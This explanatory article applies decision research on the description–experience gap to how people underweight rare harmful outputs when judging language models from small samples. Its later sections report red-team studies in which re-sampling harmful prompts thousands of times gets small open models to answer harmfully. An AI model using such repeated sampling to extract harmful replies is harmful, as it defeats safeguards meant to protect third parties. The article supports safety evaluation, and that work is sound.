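# Underweighting rare harmful outputs when people judge AI models from small samples

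## What is the description–experience gap?

The description–experience gap is a systematic difference between the choices people make after reading the probabilities and the choices they make after only seeing outcomes. For example, suppose a language model gives a dangerous reply to a certain request once in every thousand tries. One tester sends the request fifty times and gets only harmless replies. A colleague just reads the figure "1 in 1,000" in a report. Both face the same risk, but research on gambles suggests that the tester will act as if it were smaller than the colleague believes it is.

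In those experiments, people who have sampled a gamble tend to choose as if its rare outcomes mattered less than their probability warrants, while people who have read the odds tend to choose as if those outcomes mattered more. The question for AI models is whether people who use them for tasks (users), search for their failures (red-teamers) or judge from evidence whether they are safe enough to release (evaluators) also give too little weight to rare dangerous outputs.

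The one-in-a-thousand figure is a harm probability, meaning the probability that one output sampled from the model in response to a given prompt is harmful. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the same quantity the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They are concerned about a model that behaves well throughout a small beta test and then reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

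### Two ways to learn about a gamble

The standard yardstick for a gamble is its expected value. Multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

A 10% chance of losing 32 points has an expected value of 0.1 × (−32) = −3.2 points, so a sure loss of 3 points is slightly better on average.

In a decision from description, the experimenter tells people the possible outcomes and the probability of each. In a decision from experience, people typically see two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Pressing a button draws one outcome at random from the gamble behind it, and people learn about the gamble only from these draws.

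*The description–experience gap in risky choice* (Hertwig and Erev, 2009) compares the different ways experimenters have set up the buttons. In the sampling paradigm, people press as often as they like without winning or losing anything, then make one choice that counts. In the repeated-choice paradigm, every press both pays out and gives information, so people can't explore safely first.

In repeated-choice experiments with partial feedback, people see only the outcome of the button they pressed, while with full feedback they also see what the other button would have paid. Under partial feedback, someone who gets a bad result early may abandon that button for good and never find out that it was usually fine. Hertwig and Erev call this the hot-stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and avoided all stoves afterwards.

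### The 2004 experiment

In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, compared description with free sampling in 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Barron and Erev had reported the gap with repeated choice a year earlier, and Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, credit three papers from those years with establishing it. The 2004 experiment compared the two ways of learning in the simplest form.

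Half the students read the odds, while the other half pressed buttons until they felt ready to choose. The second group pressed a median of 15 times per problem, counting both buttons. Twenty-five people in each group answered each problem. Each point was worth two cents. The researchers counted an event as rare if its probability was 0.2 or less, a cut-off they admitted was somewhat arbitrary.

There were six problems. Four of them set a gamble against a sure thing:

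| Gamble (otherwise 0) | Sure option | Rare outcome of the gamble | Took the gamble, from description | Took the gamble, from experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 | Winning nothing | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 | Winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 | Losing nothing | 72% | 44% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 | Losing 32 | 36% | 72% |

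The last row comes closest to a safety decision. Accepting the sure loss of 3 is like taking a precaution, and gambling is like skipping the precaution and probably avoiding harm. Twice as many people gambled when they had learned about the risk by sampling as when they had read a description of it, even though the gamble lost more on average.

In the other two problems, both options were gambles. When people chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3, 64% chose the 2.5% chance from description and 12% from experience. When they chose between a 20% chance of 4 and a 25% chance of 3, 64% chose the 20% chance from description and 44% from experience, the only one of the six differences that was not statistically significant. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average. Wulff and colleagues later found a smaller average gap across dozens of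 data sets, roughly 10 to 13 points depending on the scoring.

### Reading a weight off a choice

"Underweighting" an outcome means choosing as if it were less probable than it is. Nobody in the experiment stated a weight, so researchers infer underweighting from what people picked.

In the last row of the table, suppose someone cares only about average points and treats the chance of losing 32 as some number w. That person takes the gamble if 32w is less than 3, which means w is below about 0.094, while the true probability is 0.1. Taking the gamble is therefore consistent with underweighting the probability, though perhaps only slightly. Someone who weighs the probability correctly or overweights it takes the sure loss of 3, so the 64% who chose it from description may have overweighted the probability or weighed it correctly.

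Taste for risk also complicates the interpretation of these choices. A person who hates a sure loss might gamble even with an accurate idea of the odds, so the pattern across the whole table is more informative than any single row. Among gains and losses alike, most of the students who had sampled took the gamble when its rare outcome was bad and declined it when its rare outcome was good. Underweighting the rare outcome would produce this reversal, but a general liking for risk would not. Even so, Regenwetter and Robinson, in *The construct-behavior gap in behavioral decision research* (2017), use the description–experience gap to warn against inferring "overweighting" or "underweighting" from pairwise choices without a formal theory that links the two.

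Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, stress that underweighting is measured against the true probability, not the frequency a person happened to see. Someone who presses a button five times, never sees the −32 and then takes the gamble counts as underweighting it, although she may have treated the evidence she saw sensibly. Underweighting also doesn't have to involve a mistaken belief. Hertwig and Erev cite studies that asked people who had sampled to estimate how common the rare event was, and their estimates were about right, or a little high, relative to what they had seen.

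A gap between two groups is even weaker evidence of underweighting than a single group's choices are. Suppose an event has a true probability of 10%, and readers treat it as if it were 16% and samplers as if it were 12%. There is a gap, but both groups overweight the event. In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) ran versions of the task in which the sampled cards matched the true odds. When they fitted a model of choice to the results, they also found that rare events were overweighted in both formats.

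The same caution applies to a safety team. If people who read a model's failure rate are more worried than people who tried the model, the second group may be too relaxed, the first may be too worried, or both may be off in the same direction. To tell which, the team needs to know the true probability of harm and what a sensible response to it would be.

### Published rates, testing and everyday use

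A published failure rate is a description. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to get round the model's safeguards and obtain help with hacking), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader of those figures is in roughly the same position as the students who read the odds, except that the students saw the exact odds of the gamble on offer, whereas each of OpenAI's figures is an average over test prompts that it selected. Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates" also describes the model's behaviour, but it gives readers no probability to overweight or underweight.

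Testing before release looks more like free sampling, and Wulff and colleagues give beta testing software as an example of learning from experience. A tester can look at as many outputs as time allows, usually loses nothing when one is bad, and then makes or informs a decision that has consequences. The comparison is imperfect because a button in the laboratory always draws from the same gamble, while a tester keeps changing the prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, with no intention of attacking the model, could change the probability of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. Sampling one reply to each of fifty different prompts is therefore closer to pressing fifty different buttons once each.

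Ordinary use of a model resembles repeated choice, because each request either gets some work done or fails to, and adds to the user's impression of the model. Feedback is normally partial, since the user does not see what a rival model would have written. A product that shows two models' answers side by side comes closer to full feedback. The comparison is weakest on payoffs, because a laboratory participant who draws −32 loses 32 points, while a user who asks for and gets working instructions for a poison may be pleased, and someone else is harmed.

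It matters which paradigm is the right comparison, because the paradigms can give different results. In *Description- versus experience-based choice*, Camilleri and Newell (2011) gave people in every experience group 100 draws, enough for almost everyone's sample to be close to the true odds. People chose the option favored by underweighting rare events 37.5% of the time from description and 51.9% after free sampling. In repeated choice, they chose it about 75% of the time, with or without feedback on the other option.

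Free samplers who had seen many draws differed from the readers but did not clearly underweight rare outcomes, whereas people who gained or lost something on every draw did. In *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, Erev writes that people who get such feedback behave as if they believe "it won't happen to me". If the comparison with AI holds, long everyday use of a model could breed more complacency than an equally long period of testing. However, that is an inference from experiments with buttons and points, and the gambles involved far more common events. The rarest outcome in the 2004 experiment had a probability of 2.5%, 25 times the harm probability in the opening example.

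### Absent, unnoticed or discounted

A rare harmful output can fail to influence a judgement for quite different reasons, and "underweighting" in the broad sense covers all of them.

A rare harmful output may be absent from the sample. The tester with fifty harmless replies has no harmful one to misjudge, and about 95% of testers who sampled fifty replies would be in the same position. Angell and colleagues tested this with 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When they took one reply to each request, with the model always picking its likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests produced something harmful. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, 74% of the requests did so at least once. Someone who read only the single replies, however carefully, could badly underestimate how many of the requests can produce harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly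 cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

A rare harmful output may be in the sample but go unnoticed. This rarely happens with gambles, where the screen shows a loss as "−32". But nothing marks a wrong drug dose in the middle of a fluent answer, or a security hole in code that runs. Hertwig and Wulff include errors of observation and signals too weak to detect among the reasons experience can mislead people about risk. A user who lacks the expertise to notice a harmful output remembers it as another good one, which is arguably worse than not having sampled it.

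Or a tester may see the dangerous reply, recognise that it is dangerous, and still approve the model because the other replies were fine. Of the three possibilities, only this one is a fault in how people weigh the evidence they have.

The 2004 data give a first indication of how absence and discounting combine. In the problem with the 10% chance of losing 32, twelve of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its probability would predict, in some cases never. All twelve took the gamble. The other thirteen saw it at least as often as expected, and six of them (46%) took the gamble, compared with 36% of the people who had read the odds. Most of the gap in that problem therefore came from unlucky or short samples. The remaining ten points might reflect discounting, but with only thirteen people they could equally be noise.

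## How large is the gap, and when does it appear?

The 2004 experiment had 25 people per group answering each problem, which was enough to show a gap but too few to measure it precisely. To measure it more precisely, Wulff and colleagues gathered the free-sampling experiments available by the end of 2016 and reanalysed the individual choices, which most of the original researchers shared on request. The pool contains 80 data sets, with 45,239 decisions from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 decisions from description by 2,208 people.

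To qualify for the pool, an experiment had to offer two options with at most five outcomes each, let people sample for free, and tell them nothing about the odds beforehand. Its participants therefore differ from a tester who reads a model's published failure rates before trying the model.

### Scoring the gap

Samplers may take a gamble more often than readers in one problem and less often in another, so researchers need a rule for combining the differences across problems. Wulff and colleagues used two such rules.

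The simple rule depends only on whether the rare outcome is good or bad. Choosing an option with a bad rare outcome counts as underweighting, and so does passing up an option with a good one. The gap is the percentage of such choices among samplers minus the percentage among readers. In the 2004 problem with a 10% chance of losing 32, the gap is 72 − 36 = 36 percentage points.

The other rule uses cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to described gambles in 1992. With their parameter values, the model gives small probabilities too much weight. It predicts a choice for every problem, and the gap is the share of readers' choices it predicts correctly minus the share of samplers' choices it predicts correctly. The two rules make the same prediction in only 67% of the decisions from experience, so it matters whether a result holds under both.

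The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points on the simple rule, with 21 of 33 data sets in the expected direction, and 13.4 points on the prospect-theory rule, with 29 of 35 in that direction. A company that ran one such experiment on its own staff could therefore easily find no gap in that direction.

Small studies with weak results may go unpublished, which would inflate the average gap. Wulff and colleagues checked for this by plotting each study's gap against its precision. The plots were slightly lopsided, as they would be if some weak results were missing. Filling in the presumed missing studies did not change the conclusions.

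### Safe options and rare outcomes

The gap was about 20 points on both rules when one option was safe, but only 2.1 points on the simple rule and 7.5 on the prospect-theory rule when both options were risky. Only 28% of the choices included a safe option, so the overall average would have been higher with a larger share of such choices.

Wulff and colleagues also split the problems by the probability of the rarest outcome and did the same for nine data sets from repeated-choice experiments with partial feedback. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, with positive numbers for gaps in the usual direction.

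| Options | Probability of rarest outcome | Free sampling, simple rule | Free sampling, prospect-theory rule | Repeated choice, simple rule | Repeated choice, prospect-theory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and risky | 15% or less | 23.5 | 23.5 | 27.6 | 24.6 |
| Safe and risky | Over 15% | 17.1 | 18.0 | −4.3 | −2.0 |
| Both risky | 15% or less | 6.7 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 3.8 |
| Both risky | Over 15% | −2.7 | 2.0 | −2.0 | −4.3 |

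When one option was safe, the gap grew as the outcome became rarer. Wulff and colleagues conclude that rarity has this effect only when there is a safe option. Their own breakdown gives some reason for doubt, because under free sampling the gap was also larger in the rarer group when both options were risky.

Repeated choice and free sampling give similar results among problems with a safe option and an outcome whose probability is 15% or less. Across all problems, the average gap looks much bigger in repeated choice, at 21.4 points on the simple rule and 18.6 on the other, but 86% of the repeated choices included a safe option. Camilleri and Newell found far more underweighting in repeated choice than in free sampling, but they gave their free samplers 100 draws, while those in the pool typically stopped after about 20.

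A safe option matters so much partly because, when both options are risky, each can contain a rare outcome, and neglecting both may leave the choice unchanged. The scoring also cannot detect a gap when the two rules point to the same option, which happened in 40% of the choices between two risky options but only 13% of the choices with a safe option.

A gap can appear even when no outcome is rare. Ludvig and Spetch (2011), in *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins*, found that people chose differently from description than from experience when the outcomes were equally likely, as in a coin toss. So if people who have tried a model and people who have read about it disagree over whether to use it, rare harmful outputs may not be the reason.

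### Losses, money and practice

Harmful outputs are losses, so the comparison between losses and gains is relevant here. Under the prospect-theory rule, the gap was larger for losses than for gains, and it was also larger for gambles that mixed the two. Under the simple rule, there was no difference.

Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference on either rule. That is weak evidence about professionals with a lot at stake, because the bonuses in such experiments tend to be small (an average of €1.12 in one recent experiment).

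Practice may reduce the gap a little. The gap was smaller for problems that came later in a session, but only a few studies recorded the order, and elsewhere in the paper Wulff and colleagues write that order had no systematic effect on the gap. Practice here means working through a series of gambles in one sitting, which is different from an evaluator's years of seeing models fail after release.

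### Releasing a model and choosing between models

Deciding whether to release a model seems to be a choice between a safe option and a risky one. Withholding the model has fairly predictable consequences, such as delay and lost sales, while releasing it will probably go well but might do serious harm. Release decisions therefore seem to resemble the problems in which the laboratory gap is largest. A user who could do a task by hand instead of trusting a model faces a similar choice.

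The resemblance is loose because withholding a model also carries risk. A rival may release something worse in the meantime, or customers may leave for good. The more a company sees withholding as a gamble, the closer its decision comes to a choice between two risky options.

The evidence for a gap is weakest when both options are risky, as they are when someone chooses between model A and model B. If both models produce dangerous outputs equally often, someone who ignores the danger may well pick the same model as someone who weighs it properly. But if model A is slightly more useful and ten times as likely to produce something dangerous, ignoring the danger favours A.

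The gap can be large even between two risky options if one has a much rarer payoff than the other. In one of the 2004 problems, people chose between a 2.5% chance of 32 and a 25% chance of 3, and readers and samplers differed by 52 points, as much as in any of the four problems with a safe option. So although the average gap for two risky options is small, the gap may still be large when one model is much more dangerous than the other.

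### When the gap reverses

Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues (2016) found the opposite of the usual gap. *The reversed description-experience gap* reports three experiments and two further studies that reanalysed older data. When the researchers controlled for bias from unrepresentative samples, people who sampled outcomes overweighted small probabilities more than people who read descriptions of them.

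Their explanation is partly regression to the mean. A sampler has to estimate how common an outcome is, and a noisy estimate of a small number has more room to be too high than too low. They also point to unequal information in problems with a safe option. A reader knows that "3 for sure" always pays 3, while someone who has drawn 3 eight times in a row can't rule out a different outcome.

The study by Glöckner and colleagues and one by Kellen, Pachur and Hertwig supplied 56% of the meta-analysis's choices between two risky options, so its finding of almost no gap in those problems depends heavily on these two studies.

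Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, found a reversed gap even without correcting for what people had seen. In their first experiment, 219 students in Konstanz each made more than a hundred choices. When students had read about both options, 49% of their choices were consistent with overweighting the rarest outcome, compared with 55% when they had sampled both. In a repeat with 248 people online, the figures were 53% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance.

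The researchers also fitted prospect theory's weighting function to the choices:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Here, p is the probability readers were told or the frequency samplers observed, w is the weight the outcome receives, and γ is estimated from people's choices. When γ is 1, w equals p. Lower values of γ give small probabilities extra weight. In the first experiment, γ averaged 0.81 for readers and 0.62 for samplers. With those values, a 10% chance of winning a prize counts as about 14% for readers and about 18% for samplers who saw the prize in a tenth of their draws.

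Two features of these experiments help explain why the usual gap was missing. About 90% of the problems had two risky options, and people drew more samples than usual, over 16 per option in the first experiment. Tiede and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the meta-analysis and found the usual gap mostly in studies where people averaged fewer than 15 samples per option. In studies with more draws, the gap tended to shrink or reverse.

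A plausible explanation combines two opposing tendencies. Short samples often miss the rare outcome, while people who have seen it may give it too much weight. This explanation is incomplete, because Wulff and colleagues still found a gap in the usual direction among the small share of choices where the sample closely matched the true odds.

Fifteen outputs would usually be a very small sample for judging an AI model. Fifteen draws from a gamble with a 10% outcome produce that outcome 1.5 times on average. If a model's outputs are harmful 1 time in 1,000, a tester would have to read 1,500 of them to see as many harmful ones on average. If the gap depends on how many times people see the rare outcome, most people who try out a model by hand are more likely to show the usual gap than the reversed one.

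### One option tried, the other read about

Many decisions about AI models mix the two ways of learning. A company may have used one model for months and be considering replacing it with one it has only read about. Tiede and colleagues tested a simple version of this in both their experiments, with a third group who read the odds of one option and drew samples from the other.

Rare outcomes counted about the same whether they belonged to the described option or the sampled one, whereas the usual gap would have given them more weight in the described option. In the first experiment, 51% of choices were consistent with overweighting the rarest outcome when it was in the described option, and 53% when it was in the sampled one. In the second, both figures were 53%. People also showed no reliable preference for either the sampled or the described option. Tiede and colleagues suggest that people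 treat the two options in the same way so that they can compare them.

Other experiments of this kind have given different results. Tiede and colleagues describe one by Ert and Trautmann (2014), who had people choose between a described option and a sampled option with identical odds. People's preference for the sampled option grew as the prize became more likely, which is consistent with the usual gap. However, the analysis did not account for what each person had drawn, so unrepresentative samples might explain the result.

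*Outcome uncertainty influences probability perception and risk attitudes* (2021) reports two experiments that also paired described and experienced options with equal odds, at 20%, 50% and 80%. People trying to win generally preferred the experienced option, while those trying to avoid losses generally preferred the described one. These preferences were the same at 20% and 80%, which the usual gap can't explain. If this pattern carried over to AI, people worried about harm would tend to prefer a model with a published failure rate to an equally risky one they had tried. However, the experiments didn't test outcomes rarer than 20%.

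The experiments by Tiede and colleagues are the most informative of the three for comparing models, because they covered the widest range of problems and the second was a preregistered repeat of the first. But their participants sampled a lot, with a median of 19 draws from the sampled option in the first experiment and 15 in the second. In a simulation based on the fitted choices, the gap was 1.5 points after 20 draws and 4.9 points after five. A manager who tries a model on five prompts is closer to the five-draw case.

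The findings may also apply only to side-by-side comparison. Tiede and colleagues note that description and experience do produce different valuations when people price one option at a time. Approving or rejecting a single model is arguably more like pricing one option than choosing between several.

### From one in ten to one in a million

The hardest step is extrapolating from the probabilities in these experiments to those that matter for AI. The rare outcomes in the six problems from 2004 had probabilities between 2.5% and 20%, an eightfold range. A probability of 1 in 100,000 is 2,500 times smaller than 2.5%. Even a harm probability of 1 in 100 million would produce about ten harmful outputs in a billion requests, the scale that concerns Jones and colleagues.

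The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues can't show whether the gap differs between a 3% outcome and a one-in-a-million outcome. When they plotted the gap against rarity, they averaged over steps of four percentage points, so both outcomes would fall in the same step.

A rough calculation shows that the trend is a poor guide to the gap for such rare events. For free sampling with a safe option, the gap on the simple rule was 17.1 points for outcomes with probabilities above 15% and 23.5 for rarer ones. Suppose, as a guess, that the typical probability was 20% in the first group and 10% in the second. Two ways of extending the trend fit these numbers exactly. If the gap rises in a straight line as the probability falls, it reaches about 30 points at zero and is close to that at every AI failure rate worth worrying about. If it rises by the same amount each time the probability halves, it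 passes 100 points, which is impossible, before the probability reaches 1 in 100,000.

Rarity might widen the gap because people who sample are more likely to miss a rarer outcome. Someone who draws ten times from a gamble misses a 10% outcome 35% of the time, a 2.5% outcome 78% of the time, and a 1-in-1,000 outcome 99% of the time. Below that, nearly all samplers miss the outcome, so making it rarer still can hardly change their choices. What happens to the gap then depends mostly on people who read the stated odds, who may be alarmed by "1 in 100,000" or may treat it as zero.

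The weighting function can't settle that either. With the γ for readers from the first experiment by Tiede and colleagues, a stated chance of 1 in 100,000 would count as about 9 in 100,000. With the γ for samplers, an observed frequency of 1 in 100,000 would count as about 79 in 100,000. These are large distortions, but they come from extending a curve far beyond the gambles it was fitted to. About a third of the problems in that experiment had no outcome with a probability of 20% or less.

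The size of the stakes also makes very rare losses hard to test in experiments. A 10% chance of losing 32 points is an average loss of 3.2 points. For a 1-in-100,000 chance to produce the same average loss, the amount at risk would have to be 320,000 points, or $6,400 at the 2004 rate of two cents a point, which few experimenters could collect from a student.

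## How often does a small sample contain no harmful output?

Suppose each output from a model is harmful with probability p, whatever the model produced before it. A single output is then harmless with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and n in a row with probability

P(no harmful output) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If one in every 1,000 of a model's outputs is harmful, the chance that a sample of 100 contains no harmful output is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. About nine in ten testers who each read 100 outputs will therefore see nothing wrong. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful output has to read 2,995. If people use the released model a million times, it will produce about 1,000 harmful outputs.

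Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the same chance for the sizes of real safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100. The table shows how often a test would contain no harmful output.

| Harm probability | 250 outputs | 520 outputs | 2,100 outputs | 10,000 outputs |
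|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

A test with 520 outputs will almost always catch a 1-in-100 problem and almost always miss a 1-in-10,000 problem.

### Most testers see too few, and a few see too many

Small samples give the correct harm rate on average. If 1,000 testers each read 100 outputs from the model with a harm probability of 1 in 1,000, they will see about 100 harmful outputs among 100,000, which is the true rate. But about 905 of them will see none, about 90 will see one, and about five will see two or more. No individual tester observes the true rate of 0.1%, because even one harmful output in 100 is a rate of 1%, ten times too high.

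This lopsidedness is called skew, and for the binomial distribution, which describes such counts, it equals

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(np(1 − p))

The skewness is zero when p is one half. It is positive for rarer outcomes, and it grows as the outcome gets rarer or the sample gets smaller. The number of times a 10% outcome appears in ten draws has a skewness of 0.84, while the number of harmful outputs in 100 outputs from the 1-in-1,000 model has a skewness of 3.2.

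Wulff and colleagues use this skew to help explain the description–experience gap. They write that most people will see a rare outcome less often than expected unless they sample forever. This claim is a little too strong, because if testers each read 1,900 outputs from the 1-in-1,000 model, the expected number of harmful outputs is 1.9, and only 43% of testers see fewer than that. But when testers each read up to about 690 outputs, more than half see no harmful ones, and few people who try out a model by hand read that many.

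### Thirty testers and one decision

Suppose a company has thirty testers who each read 100 outputs from the same model. Together they see three harmful outputs on average and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, but about 27 of the thirty see none.

The result depends on how the company combines the testers' evidence. If it asks each tester for an impression and follows the majority, the model will pass practically every time. If it adds up the counts, it gets a rough but unbiased estimate of the harm probability. Averaging the testers' observed rates works equally well, because 27 zeros and three rates of 1% average 0.1%, but taking the median rate gives zero.

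If any harmful output blocks release, the model fails 95% of the time. This rule prevents a majority who happened to see no harmful output from approving the model, but it makes the decision depend on how much the company tests. A model with a harm probability of 1 in 100,000 would pass 97% of the time after 3,000 outputs and only 5% of the time after 300,000. A company that wanted to release the model would have a reason to test less, unless someone fixed the number of outputs in advance.

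Adding up counts also requires the outputs to be independent. Kaur points out that a red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the previous reply, has run only one trial. Someone has to start from scratch to run a second.

### The rule of three

A tester who has seen no harmful outputs can still put an upper limit on the harm probability. She asks how high it could be before a clean sample became a 1-in-20 surprise, which means solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05:

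p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. They advised using it for samples of more than 30.

After fifty harmless replies, the 95% upper limit on the probability of a harmful reply is about 6%. The tester from the opening example can rule out very little, because her limit is about sixty times the true probability of 1 in 1,000. After 520 harmless replies, the limit falls to 0.57%, or about 1 in 174.

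Readers can't apply the rule to a published "0%" unless they know how many outputs the developer checked. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a 0% might also be a small rate rounded down, and that repeated attempts at one task are not the same as independent trials. In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact counts of both harmful results and trials.

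People can also easily mistake the upper limit for a best estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a dye that radiologists inject to improve their images. The old dye causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one. A doctor who treated that limit as an estimate would reject the new dye even though it has caused no serious reactions.

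A cautiously high estimate of a rare event's rate can even hide a danger. When Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no known false positives. Using the rule-of-three upper limit as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, about a third of the 5.3% given by the researchers' best estimate of that rate.

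A similar problem arises when an evaluator tests for several kinds of harm separately and then combines the upper limits. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* explains that the pessimism compounds, so the combined limit is higher than a 95% limit should be.

### Bad reasoning or too little data?

For a best estimate, the tester needs to combine the sample with what she knew beforehand. One convenient Bayesian method describes her starting belief with two numbers, a and b, as if she had already seen a harmful outputs among a + b. After n more outputs, all harmless, her estimate is

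a / (a + b + n)

Someone who claims to know nothing might set both numbers to 1, which gives an estimate of 1/52, or 1.9%, after fifty harmless replies. Setting both to 0.5 is an equally standard way to express ignorance, and it gives 1.0%. Winkler and colleagues warn that these supposedly neutral starting points produce very different estimates when the event has never occurred. Both starting points are also unrealistic here, since they give a 50% chance that the first output will be harmful.

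Suppose instead that the previous version of the model had a harm probability of about 1 in 1,000, and the tester gives this as much weight as if she had seen one harmful output in 1,000 replies (a = 1, b = 999). Her estimate should fall only to 1 in 1,050 after fifty harmless replies, and to 1 in 4,000 after 3,000. Declaring the model safe after fifty would be bad reasoning, because she should still expect roughly one harmful output per thousand even though she has seen none.

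A tester can also reason well and still greatly underestimate the risk. If every earlier model of this kind had a harm probability near 1 in 100,000, she may reasonably expect the same of this one, and fifty harmless replies give her no reason to revise that estimate. If the true figure is 1 in 1,000, she underestimates the probability of harm a hundredfold. In a gambling experiment she would count as underweighting the harm, even though her error comes from a lack of data.

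Someone can lower their estimate a lot after a clean sample and still be reasoning well. In the dye example, Winkler and colleagues started from an expected risk of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that it was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, their estimate fell to 0.022%, about one-seventh of the original. They had initially believed that the risk was probably close to zero but might be much higher, and the clean record was strong evidence against the higher values. Judging whether a tester has overreacted requires knowing how uncertain she was at the start, which her final decision doesn't show.

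Kaur's calculations show how much the answer depends on the kind of harm. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's probability of producing a harmful output is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 harmless outputs, the chance that it is 1 in 1,000 falls from 50% to 44%. If one of the 520 is harmful, that chance rises from 50% to 61% instead. Neither result should change the evaluator's mind much.

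Now suppose the model's harm probability is either 1% or 0.5%. After 520 clean outputs, the chance that the higher figure is right falls from 50% to 7%. Even one harmful output in 520 would be evidence for the lower figure, because a model with a harm probability of 1% would produce about five on average. So it's reasonable to be reassured by a clean test of this size about a common harm, but not about a rare one.

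### How much people sample when they can stop

In the free-sampling experiments that Wulff and colleagues pooled, people drew a median of 20 samples per problem across both options. The median was 14 when one option was safe and 22 when both were risky. In 36% of all trials, people missed at least one possible outcome. The frequencies they saw matched the true probabilities exactly in only 1% of trials.

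Stopping early can be reasonable. As Wulff and colleagues note, the best number of draws depends on the resources sampling takes, the value of a correct choice and the person's prior beliefs. Fourteen draws may be enough when a few cents are at stake, but would be hard to defend before releasing a model to millions of people. Testers may, however, be more patient than people who press buttons for small sums.

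Red-teamers have an advantage over the participants in these experiments because they know that models can produce dangerous outputs, which gives them a reason to distrust a sample that contains none. A participant who has only drawn zeros from a button may not know that a loss of 32 is possible.

### Asking a model the same question again

Several researchers have sent models the same requests many times to measure how much a small sample misses. Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and four other small open models on the same 313 harmful questions. An automated judge scored the replies. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered harmfully.

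| Model | In a single reply | At least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Only the 10,000 replies included random variation, so the two columns differ in more than the number of replies. The judge may also have made mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would report harm for 63% of the questions after 10,000 replies to each. But the result for Olmo-3-7B shows that such mistakes could explain at most 17.9 percentage points of any figure in the right-hand column, if the judge made them equally often for every model.

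The number of replies also affected which model looked safer. With few replies per question, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 replies per question, the order had reversed. Someone who chose between them after a quick trial could therefore pick the model that was worse in heavy use.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models. Each model received each prompt 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures (which control how random the output is) and five random seeds (which fix the random choices). A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full help. The label varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model.

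Many of these changes occurred on prompts that posed little danger. A prompt counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies had the same label. By this measure, 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material were unstable, and none of the 15 about self-harm were.

Larsen also found that a single reply from Llama 3.1 8B matched the most common label among its 20 replies 92.5% of the time. Matching the most common label is the wrong standard for rare harm, because if a model refuses a request 19 times and helps once, a tester who sees one refusal counts as correct. Even 20 replies are a small sample, since they would include a harmful one only 2% of the time if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful.

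In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) compared three replies per prompt with up to 100, using about 225 prompts and four models. With three replies, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs showed no failure. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 replies.

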